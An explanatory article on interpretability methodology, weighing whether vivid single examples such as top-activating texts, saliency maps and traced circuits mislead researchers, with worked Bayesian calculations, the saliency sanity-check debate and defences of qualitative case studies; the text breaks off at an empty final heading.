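# Whether vivid single examples mislead researchers judging model internals

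## What a single example can show about the inside of a model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. A large language model has far too many internal quantities to inspect one by one, so researchers usually present a finding through a few examples, such as sentences that strongly activate one neuron or a single prompt whose processing they followed from start to finish. These examples make abstract claims easier to understand, but critics within the field argue that they also lead researchers to believe more than the evidence warrants.

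### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. For any given input a neuron takes on a number, its activation. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, and three kinds of text passing through it:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3 | 3 |
| Football report | 3 | 0 |
| Weather forecast | 0 | 3 |

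Neuron 1 is active on recipes and football, and neuron 2 on recipes and weather, so neither responds to only one topic. Combining their activations can isolate each topic if negative results are set to zero. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives 3 for football and 0 for everything else. The reverse subtraction leaves only the weather forecast, and adding the two neurons and subtracting 3 leaves only the recipe.

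A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, read as one quantity. A single neuron is the special case where every other neuron's weight is zero. A feature is a property of the input, such as being about football, that researchers think the model represents, usually along a direction. The invented layer can fit three features into two neurons because only one topic appears at a time.

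Real networks seem to do the same on a much larger scale. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Nobody knows the right combinations in advance, so researchers train a second, smaller network to look for them. This sparse autoencoder rewrites the layer's list of activations, x, as a sum:

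x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of one candidate feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training rewards sums close to the original x and penalises large values of f, so nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons, and the autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features. The autoencoders in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have between 10,000 and 100,000 features, of which only hundreds are active at once.

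Researchers use the term "feature" loosely. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) treats it as interchangeable with "activation", "neuron" and "dimension", and reserves "interpretable feature" for one whose values track a single concept. An autoencoder always produces candidate features, but they may not correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers mostly try to find out whether they do by looking at examples.

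### The examples that papers show

Researchers most commonly use a list of top-activating examples, the inputs from a dataset on which a neuron, direction or feature is most active. If the top twenty texts for a neuron are all recipes, the researcher labels it "cooking". Often a language model writes the label instead. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) compares one such label with the feature's top activations and finds signs that the label is partly inaccurate.

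A list of the examples that activate a unit most strongly leaves out most of the unit's behaviour. Suppose recipes push a neuron to 3.2 and football reports push it only to 2.9. The top of the list is then all recipes. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one if researchers check only the top examples. Even a good feature can be less specific when it is weakly active. One of theirs responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the word pieces a model processes) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% above an activation of 5. The choice of dataset matters too. The top sentences for neuron 221 in the language model BERT suggest different meanings in different datasets.

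For image models, researchers can also synthesise an input. In the procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), software starts from random noise and alters the image step by step to raise the unit's activation. Without constraints, this produces noisy patterns that activate the unit but never occur in photographs, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural images. The method helps separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation in the dataset, but it tends to produce one extreme case. The article gives the example of a unit whose synthesised image looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes, although one of the real photographs that activated it showed a spoon. When the software had to produce several dissimilar images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and "fur texture" became the better description.

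A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to a single decision by the network, typically by calculating how much the output would shift if each part changed slightly. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a viewer who sees a heat map highlighting a cat's ears and concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. However, some saliency methods produce nearly the same map after a researcher has randomised the network.

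The most elaborate kind of example is a traced computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. To find out whether the model had identified Texas along the way or just memorised the pairing, the researchers built a substitute for it out of 30 million sparsely active features and drew a graph of which features influenced which on that prompt. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin; a shortcut ran alongside it. Since the graph describes the substitute, they then tested the original model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on features for California, and its answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention makes the trace much better evidence about the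 Dallas prompt than the graph alone, but it doesn't show how many other prompts work the same way.

### Vividness

All of these are easy to picture, which is a large part of their appeal. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave the standard definition of vividness in 1980. According to *Who Believes the Hype?* (Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman, 2011), they described vivid information as stirring the emotions, being concrete enough to picture, and feeling close to the reader in time, in place or through the senses. A heat map on a cat's ears is concrete, a feature that responded to threats would stir the emotions, and a prompt that readers could type in themselves feels close. By contrast, the Arabic feature's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. That number carries far more information about the feature than any sample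 sentence does, but hardly anyone will remember it.

Freling (2014) distinguishes anecdotal information, which describes one specific instance, from statistical information, which summarises a series of instances in numbers. Anecdotes tend to be more vivid, but vividness is a separate property, since a single case can be dull and a chart can be striking. Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness does not mention truth or typicality, so a vivid example may also be representative.

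### Existence claims and prevalence claims

An existence claim is a claim that something happens at least once, such as "On this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku went through Texas to reach Austin." A prevalence claim is a claim about how often it happens, or that it is typical. "Language models answer two-step questions by taking two steps" is a prevalence claim, and it is much broader than the claim about Haiku.

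A single example is enough to show that something exists inside a model if the method used to find it faithfully reflects the model. Leavitt and Morcos think the field too often leaves that assumption unchecked, along with a second one, that an individual instance faithfully reflects the phenomenon it illustrates. A claim about how common the phenomenon is needs both assumptions to hold.

Careful papers distinguish showing that something exists from showing how common it is. Bricken and colleagues first present a few features, which they call cherry-picked, as an existence proof. To assess the typical feature, they then have a rater score samples from the whole range of activation without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. Lindsey and colleagues also call their case studies "existence proofs", and add that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the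 prompts they tried. Successes like the Dallas example could not have established that proportion on their own, because calculating it requires counting the failures too.

### How much one example should move a reader

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the odds form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), new evidence changes them by multiplication:

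odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if a stated alternative is true.

A reader might start out thinking that two hypotheses about an autoencoder with 4,096 features are equally likely. Under the first, each feature independently has a one-in-two chance of having a clear meaning. Under the second, the chance is one in a thousand. A researcher then shows the reader one feature with a clear meaning.

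The same clear feature can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the researcher chose it. Suppose each of 4,096 features has a 0.5 chance of being clear under a generous hypothesis and a 0.001 chance under a stingy one, and the two hypotheses start at even odds. If the researcher drew the feature at random, a clear one is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 times as probable under the generous hypothesis, so the odds become 500 to 1 in its favor. If the researcher searched all 4,096 features and showed the best, the probability of finding a clear one is practically 1 under the generous hypothesis and 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 0.98, under the stingy one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, and the odds stay close to even.

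A showcase example is hardly evidence of how common clear features are, while a randomly chosen example is a little more informative than people tend to think. A single clear feature drawn at random can be strong evidence that clear features are not extremely rare. It does little to distinguish between half of the features being clear and nine-tenths being clear, since drawing a clear feature is only 1.8 times as likely in the second case.

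The alternative hypothesis matters as much as how the example was selected. If an equally convincing example would be just as likely in a model without the structure it seems to show, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however striking the example is. This is a real concern because *Feature Visualization* reports that even random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than neurons do.

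### Three errors that are easy to confuse

When a good example leaves a reader with a false belief about a model, the fault could lie in any of three places. People who complain about "cherry-picking" or "anecdotes" tend to lump them together.

A single example may be unrepresentative. Researchers cherry-pick when they show favourable cases without showing how they chose them, and Leavitt and Morcos point out that this can be unintentional. Choosing a favourable case doesn't mislead readers if the paper discloses the choice. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* explains that its case had relatively few active features, which made it "a fairly clean example to inspect", and notes that it is only one example. If the paper had omitted this, a reader who took the case as typical would have reasoned well from a false premise, and the fault would lie in the sample and the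 reporting.

The reader may give the example too much weight, even knowing how the researcher found the case and perhaps the overall frequencies. The reader then updates further than the likelihood ratio allows, for example to odds of 10 to 1 after seeing the searched-out feature above. Of the three errors, only this one is a bias in the reader's mind, so detecting it requires experiments on readers rather than an audit of published examples.

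A claim may also be too broad for the evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) treat this as a recurring fault of current work and illustrate it with refusal, a model's declining to answer a request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A researcher can overclaim in the same way without a vivid example, even from a large random sample with flawless statistics, so better sampling would not fix the problem.

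### Where the positions part

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to question their own "wow". Lindsey and colleagues accept that their cases are a biased sample, but still hold that qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as a microscope is judged by the discoveries made with it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Leavitt and Morcos call intuition indispensable as a first step, and Lindsey and colleagues check their cases by intervention.

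Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what an example is used to show. Leavitt and Morcos consider a proof of existence typically weak, unless there was strong prior evidence that the thing did not exist. In Bayesian terms, an example is valuable when the prior odds were low and the likelihood ratio is high. People who think interpretability papers mostly report surprising existence claims will therefore find the examples valuable, while people who think authors and readers infer "this is how models work" from "this happens" will find them dangerous.

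The other key questions are empirical. One is how often a convincing example turns out to be unrepresentative after a wider look, because that rate largely determines the likelihood ratio a reader should use. Another is whether vivid cases shift judgement more than dull ones with the same content; Hales and colleagues describe the experimental record as mixed. If they do, it matters whether expertise protects against the effect, since the readers in question are specialists. Whether the effect exists also matters for choosing a remedy. If a reader overestimates a case only because nobody mentioned the search behind it, the paper needs one more sentence, but that sentence will do little for a reader who knows about the search and is swayed anyway.

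## The case that examples mislead the field

The fullest statement of the complaint dates from 2020, when Leavitt and Morcos were at Facebook AI Research. They start by warning that people wrongly expect high-dimensional spaces to behave like low-dimensional ones. In one dimension, most samples from a bell curve fall near the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of them lie in a thin shell about 32 standard deviations (√1,000) from the centre, because every dimension adds its own deviation to the distance. Layers of neural networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a researcher who pictures them in two or three can go wrong without noticing.

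### Why a good picture feels like an explanation

Examples get around this difficulty because anyone can understand a photograph or a sentence, but Leavitt and Morcos distrust them for the same reason. They write that "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension", whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts. If a false picture feels as clear as a true one, researchers can't use that feeling to tell them apart. Leavitt and Morcos think this helps to explain why the field so often fails to check its two basic assumptions, that the method reflects the model and that the instance reflects the phenomenon.

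They also compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see in inkblots what is already on their minds. A researcher who expects a unit to detect dogs may well find a dog in an ambiguous image. Inspection by eye also leaves many small choices open, such as which images to look at and when to stop, and each choice can let the researcher drift towards the expected answer.

A viewer looking at a picture of a single neuron can easily assume that the picture captures the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron does some well-defined part of the network's work, and that it behaves like the rest of the network. Leavitt and Morcos borrow a counterexample to the first assumption. If a neuron responds to images of random static, software that synthesises the "optimal" image for it may produce a plain grey square, which is the average of those images but looks nothing like them. They challenge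 the second assumption with a language model that had a "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When other researchers removed this neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. Removal is a limited test, however, because other neurons may carry the same information.

### What the saliency tests found

Their most detailed case is the saliency map. An image classifier gives each image a score for every class, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score, which is how fast the score changes with the brightness of each pixel. If a model computed its score from two pixels as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map would be (w₁, w₂), so a model with different weights would have a different map. Researchers then developed variants that tend to look better than the plain gradient, such as Guided Backpropagation, which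 discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first test, the researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from output to input, until nothing learned was left. They drew a new map at each of the 17 steps. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled "seven", and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising, so it learns nothing about what makes a zero a zero. If a map explains why a network trained on the correct labels recognises a zero, it ought to look different for a network trained on shuffled ones.

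The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed. Their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps also looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

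Some methods fell in between, and they show most clearly how the eye can miss a fault. These methods multiply the gradient by the image, or do something close to it. An invented image of four pixels, two black (0) and two white (1), is enough to show what happens:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
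| Gradient, randomised network | −1 | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Map, randomised network | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

The black pixels are zero in both maps, whatever the network does, so the outline of the white shape always appears. If the software draws only the size of each number, the two maps look nearly alike. With the signs included, they disagree about both white pixels. Pixel 3 counts for the class and pixel 4 against it in the trained network, and the reverse is true in the randomised one. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference between unsigned and signed maps in real networks. The bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks, but the rank correlation between the signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

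The fault was hard to see because the maps matched what people expected. In a typical test photograph, the named object sits in the middle and has strong edges, which also draw the human eye, so an edge map marks roughly what a person would have pointed at. Nobody had an independent record of what the network used, so viewers could only judge whether the map looked sensible. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that these methods supplied "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true.

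Researchers exposed the problem with a random control, running the same analysis on a network known to have learned nothing. A fairer sample of maps would not have helped. When a randomised network produces plausible maps as readily as a trained one, even a hundred plausible maps chosen at random are no evidence that the maps reflect what the trained network learned.

### How far the verdict holds

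Later work has disputed which methods should fail sanity checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps from the two could both be right. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and distinctive. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. This evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, which is the practice in dispute.

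Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a useless method can get an excellent score, because the test rewards maps that change when the network changes, and a map of pure noise changes every time. They also showed that some similarity between maps before and after randomization is legitimate. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should stay blank there even after the top layers are randomized. This defence only covers networks whose lower layers are intact. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient in a different test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and recorded how the network's score changed.

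So the 2018 list of which methods passed and failed is not a reliable ranking. The narrower finding, that viewers can't tell by looking whether a plausible map depends on the model, has held up better. Binder and colleagues themselves consider comparison by eye too subjective, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it.

### Judging methods by their best cases

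Saliency maps mostly cast doubt on the first assumption, that the method reflects the model. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) are more concerned with the second in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works. They call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" because many papers showcase individual successes, often in toy models. "Pervasive" is their judgement from reading the literature, not a count.

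Vivid examples lead readers to overrate a method. A slower and possibly worse harm is that they influence which methods other researchers build on. Suppose one method explains 5 neurons in 100 very well and the rest not at all, while another explains 60 in 100 fairly well. If each paper shows its best neuron, the first method looks better, and other researchers will build on it. Räuker and colleagues fear that this steers the field towards methods that only handle simple parts of a network, since those parts make the best illustrations. They want papers to report results on cases picked at random, or picked by someone trying to make the method fail. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, still lists cherry-picked achievements among the field's challenges.

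The harshest version of this case is AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), which reviews five lines of work that once caused excitement and concludes that "none have stood the test of time". Only three of the five are about misleading examples. Synthesised images of what a neuron responds to look much stranger when nobody has selected them, saliency maps stayed much the same under randomisation, and a BERT neuron's apparent meaning did not carry over to another dataset. The other two failed differently. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, which can happen without anyone having been fooled by an anecdote.

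"None" is also too strong. Joshi and colleagues describe a paper in which researchers reverse-engineered an algorithm inside a network, and they report that several groups have independently replicated its findings. The essay's author also has a rival approach to promote, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons.

### Which complaints persist

Much of this criticism applies to older work. Researchers now often test an explanation by intervening on the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas example. If the answer had remained Austin, that would have counted against their explanation. Leavitt and Morcos asked for this kind of test, which an explanation can fail. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to the standard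 of falsifiability than heat maps did, and they rate its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

Critics also find problems that remain even when researchers test features by intervening on them. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, and the same change can work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. Sometimes several different features seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

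To show why it is hard to choose an interpretation, Lee and colleagues describe a model that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a gender. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession. Researchers could separate the two with an input that breaks the link between them, but not with examples from the training data, however many they collect.

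Their scorecard rates four families of methods on whether they produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None gets a clear yes on all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two, while attention maps, which show how strongly a model connects the words of its input, fail all three. Circuit tracing has no row of its own, so the scorecard gives little indication of whether the newest causal work would pass.

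In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten papers for a statement of the conditions under which an experiment would show that one mechanism, rather than another, caused a behaviour. None had a section on this. Five treated a good score on a validation measure as causal support, and three partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately and don't claim that they are typical. They also report finding no such section in a second set of thirty papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely be mentioned.

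In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a language model to compare 186 claims with the methods behind them. It rated 53.5% of the claims as worded more strongly than the method supports. The figure was 41.9% when the same model repeated the job with a fixed prompt, so the exact rate means little. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the rate is not evidence that the findings are wrong. About four-fifths of the claims rested on interventions, and a typical overstatement turned "changing these components changes the output" into "this is *the* circuit".

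### Whether vividness was the cause

All these failures show that researchers trusted methods or conclusions more than they should have. The critics' explanation also requires that researchers would have believed less if the same evidence had been less vivid. None of these works measured that. Adebayo and colleagues call it "not inconceivable that an analyst could confuse" a map from a network trained on shuffled labels with a legitimate one, but their experiments compared maps, not the beliefs of analysts. Leavitt and Morcos infer the appeal of saliency maps from their popularity, but the maps could equally have been popular because they were easy to compute. They also cite two studies with human participants. In one, the maps did not help people predict what a network would answer, and in the other they helped only slightly. This is evidence that the maps were not very useful, but not that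 people trusted them too much.

Bad statistics can produce the same false findings even without a vivid example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10,000 spots of pure noise would yield about 500 false positives.

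The paper reproduces the effect in a language model. Its authors gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and looked for signs that it represented whether each review was positive. They found correlations significant at the 5% level, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations also did better than chance. The misleading evidence here consists of correlations and accuracy figures rather than vivid examples. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The authors think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If so, a researcher who has found one good fit, vivid or not, has little reason to stop there.

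The critics' own evidence has a selection problem, too. Saliency maps became a case study because they had gone wrong, and a list of five disappointments can't be used to estimate what share of findings disappoint. The dead salmon is also a striking single case, and far more people probably remember it than remember the correction for multiple comparisons.

The best support for the claim that pictures mislead researchers comes from the saliency tests, which compared visual inspection with calculation. The bird in the maps looked almost unchanged, even though the signed correlation calculated from the same maps had fallen to zero. The picture left out the information that would have exposed the fault. This is a good reason never to rely on inspection alone, but it doesn't show how much the pictures changed anyone's beliefs, or that a table of unsigned values would have done better.

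The critics all accept that examples have a use. Leavitt and Morcos write that, other things being equal, an intuitive method is strictly preferable to an unintuitive one, and Räuker and colleagues value illustrative cases as long as researchers treat them as hypotheses. On this view, a researcher can properly start with a striking picture of a neuron that seems to detect curves, but should then commit to a prediction that could fail. For instance, the researcher might predict that removing such neurons will make the network worse at recognising round objects, and that removing those most selective for curves will do the most damage.

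## The case that a striking example can be strong evidence

Critics of vivid examples accept them as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by measurement. Defenders argue that in a young field, a striking example can be better evidence than a measurement, because nobody yet knows what to measure. Two Anthropic researchers, Olah and Jermyn (2024), give the fullest version of this argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*.

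### Measuring before knowing what to measure

Most scientists train in mature fields, where an experiment can test one known hypothesis against another. A gravitational-wave experiment, for instance, might measure a quantity for which general relativity and a specific rival predict different values, so a single number can decide between them. This works only if one of the known hypotheses is probably true. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's heat would have missed the right answer, however careful the measurements, because nobody knew about nuclear physics. Likelihood ratios have the same limitation, since they compare a claim only with the alternatives someone has thought of.

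Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at an early stage, with researchers still debating whether "features" are the right way to describe a model at all. At that stage, researchers first need to find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and a single number carries too little information to suggest new hypotheses.

In 1973 the statistician Frank Anscombe published four small datasets that show how much a summary can leave out. Each has 11 points, and all four have nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation. Bowdoin College's *Anscombe's quartet* points out that they also share a best-fit line, y = 0.5x + 3, and the same average error around it. But they look very different on a graph. The first is a loose cloud around a line, the second is a smooth arch, and the third is a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, ten points have x = 8 and the last has x = 19,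 so the slope depends entirely on that one point.

Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet to argue for qualitative work, but it supports the use of single examples less than it seems. A graph of one of its datasets shows all 11 points, whereas a showcase example would be just one of them. Anscombe's own advice, quoted in Futility Closet (2021), was to "make both calculations and graphs".

A metric can also measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn complain of papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it with great rigour. The error bars can be flawless and the assertion still false. They admit to having been led astray in this way themselves, in work on sparse autoencoders. The usual training penalty, which is proportional to a feature's activation, has the side effect of shrinking strong activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024)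 describes an attempt to avoid the shrinkage with a different penalty on each activation x:

penalty = (A/B) × tanh(Bx)

A and B are constants, and tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off. If both constants are 1, the slope of the penalty is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.01 at x = 3. The penalty therefore still pushes barely active features to zero but has little effect on strongly active ones.

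The researchers measured how many features were active per input and how much of the model's performance remained when the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations. The new autoencoders offered a better trade-off between these two standard measures, "often by a wide margin". But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active far too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. They couldn't fix it and set the method aside.

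Anyone who trusted the two metrics would have adopted the worse method. Looking at features revealed the fault, but explaining it required another statistic, activation frequency.

### Averages that conceal a reversal

Even a good metric can mislead when researchers average it. Suppose they try two ways of making a model more honest and record the change in an honesty score on 100 prompts:

| Intervention | Change on 70 prompts | Change on the other 30 | Mean change |
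|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +2.5 | −2.5 | +1 |

The means are identical, but B makes the model less honest on 30 prompts. A significance test wouldn't reveal this, because it checks only whether the average effect is positive, and B's mean is more than four standard errors above zero.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note on the Alignment Forum, describes two real cases. One involved sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Results averaged over the whole dataset suggested that one autoencoder feature was important for the task. Its activations showed it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as "John" does here.

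The other case was a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half the inputs. Earlier work had reported mostly averages. Some of the variation was unrelated to the intended behaviour. For example, a vector might work better on a given dataset when the desired answer was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options in training.

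*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of writing the training prompts for steering vectors. All seven had a positive average effect across 36 datasets, yet about a third of the samples moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Steering was less reliable where the training examples pointed in many different directions, so that their average represented few of them well. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that, even with later methods, steering at normal strength still fails on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering moves nearly all of them but often makes the text incoherent or off-topic.

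In the invented case above, a single example would probably not have revealed the problem. A random prompt has a 70% chance of showing B working, and one picked for its success would always show it working. Ten random prompts would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one reversal. The illusion is therefore a good reason to look at individual cases, but only if there are several and nobody has picked them for their success. The Alignment Forum note recommends reporting the variance beside the mean. It also warns against testing explanations of the variance until one fits, since one eventually will by luck.

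### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". To separate real patterns from imagined ones, they propose looking for what they call the signal of structure. A researcher who notices a detailed pattern that nobody predicted asks whether chance, the instrument, or something else that went into the observation could have produced it. Once the researcher has ruled these out, Olah and Jermyn reason, the pattern must reflect some structure in the object of study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare this to an informal significance test without a hypothesis stated in advance.

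Olah and Jermyn's leading example is Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* (1665), which included the orderly plant units that he named "cells", as Noe recounts in *The Hooke Microscope*. A bad lens can blur an image or add a flare, but it can't produce rows of small compartments. Another example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves of a particular orientation. Olah and Jermyn show a picture of the weights between these curve detectors. They write that people could argue over how to interpret the picture, but that the pattern is too complex to be noise.

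The boldest claim made for such findings is that they hold up even if the researcher cherry-picked them. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. This seems to conflict with the earlier autoencoder example, where the search made a clear feature almost worthless as evidence, but chance could produce that feature far more easily than it could produce Hooke's cells. Searching N places multiplies the probability of a lucky find by at most N. If each of 4,096 features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking clear by luck, a search should turn up about four.

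A researcher might find a grid of 100 weights whose signs, positive or negative, exactly follow the orientations of the neurons. If each sign were a coin toss, the probability of that grid would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if the researcher had searched a million grids and would have found any of a billion different patterns equally striking, the chance of finding at least one of them would be less than 1 in 10¹⁵. For a pattern like this, it hardly matters whether the researcher disclosed the search.

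The calculation rules out only coin tosses. If some other process also produces intricate patterns, their intricacy is no evidence against it. Olah and Jermyn illustrate this limit of their test with saliency maps, some of which looked highly structured because the photograph was. When several things interact, such as a network and an image, researchers have to consider each as a possible source of the structure before they credit the network. Olah and Jermyn leave open whether the maps show something about the network, but conclude that establishing this would take a different argument or experiment.

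The same limit weakens one of Olah and Jermyn's own examples. DeepDream software produces elaborate, dreamlike images by exaggerating whatever a network detects in a picture. Olah and Jermyn argue that these images must reflect structure inside the network. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that a particular neuron has a meaning, since images synthesised for random directions can look meaningful too.

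### One patient against a theory

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have argued about single cases for decades. In *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017) credit Alfonso Caramazza, one of the best-known advocates of studying individual patients, with spelling out the assumptions behind the method. They also list patients whose individual cases changed theories of memory, language and vision.

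A single patient can count against a theory that a group study supports. Some people with brain damage can no longer read out made-up words such as "blit". One theory was that a more general problem with processing speech sounds causes this impairment. A group study supported this theory by finding that, among people with the impairment, those who were worse at handling sounds also tended to be worse at reading made-up words. But Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, point to a patient known as H.B., who was as bad at the sound tasks as many of these people but read made-up words with normal speed and accuracy. The sound problem therefore doesn't always cause the reading problem.

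The group study was unlikely to find someone like him because its researchers had recruited people who already had reading problems, which left out anyone who had trouble with sounds but read well. Nickels and colleagues say that a test of the cause should have recruited people who had trouble with sounds, however well they read. Selection can bias a correlation as well as the choice of a showcase example.

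In *Five misunderstandings about case-study research*, Flyvbjerg (2004) makes a similar argument for the social sciences. Close study of a single case is good at finding "black swans", exceptions that overturn a general rule, and Flyvbjerg thinks researchers underestimate "the force of example". Nickels and colleagues are more guarded. They write that "blind acceptance of dissociating cases is no better than blind rejection", because a patient may have had a bad day or learned a way around the problem. They want such results to be robust and replicable. An older reply, *The case against the case against group studies* (Zurif, Gardner and Brownell, 1989), rejects the idea that only single patients can reveal how the normal mind works, and calls the contest between group studies and single-case studies unprofitable.

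A single case can also involve a great deal of data. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, note that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, though they warn against judging single-subject research by the successes that are still remembered. But Ebbinghaus ran a vast number of trials. The equivalent in interpretability would be a study that tests one neuron on thousands of inputs, rather than one that looks only at the neuron's nine top-activating images.

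Generalising from one patient also requires assuming that healthy minds share the same basic organisation. This is partly easier for AI models, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a finding about one copy applies to the others. But separately trained models may differ, and so may the prompts and features within a single model.

### What a prevalence claim needs

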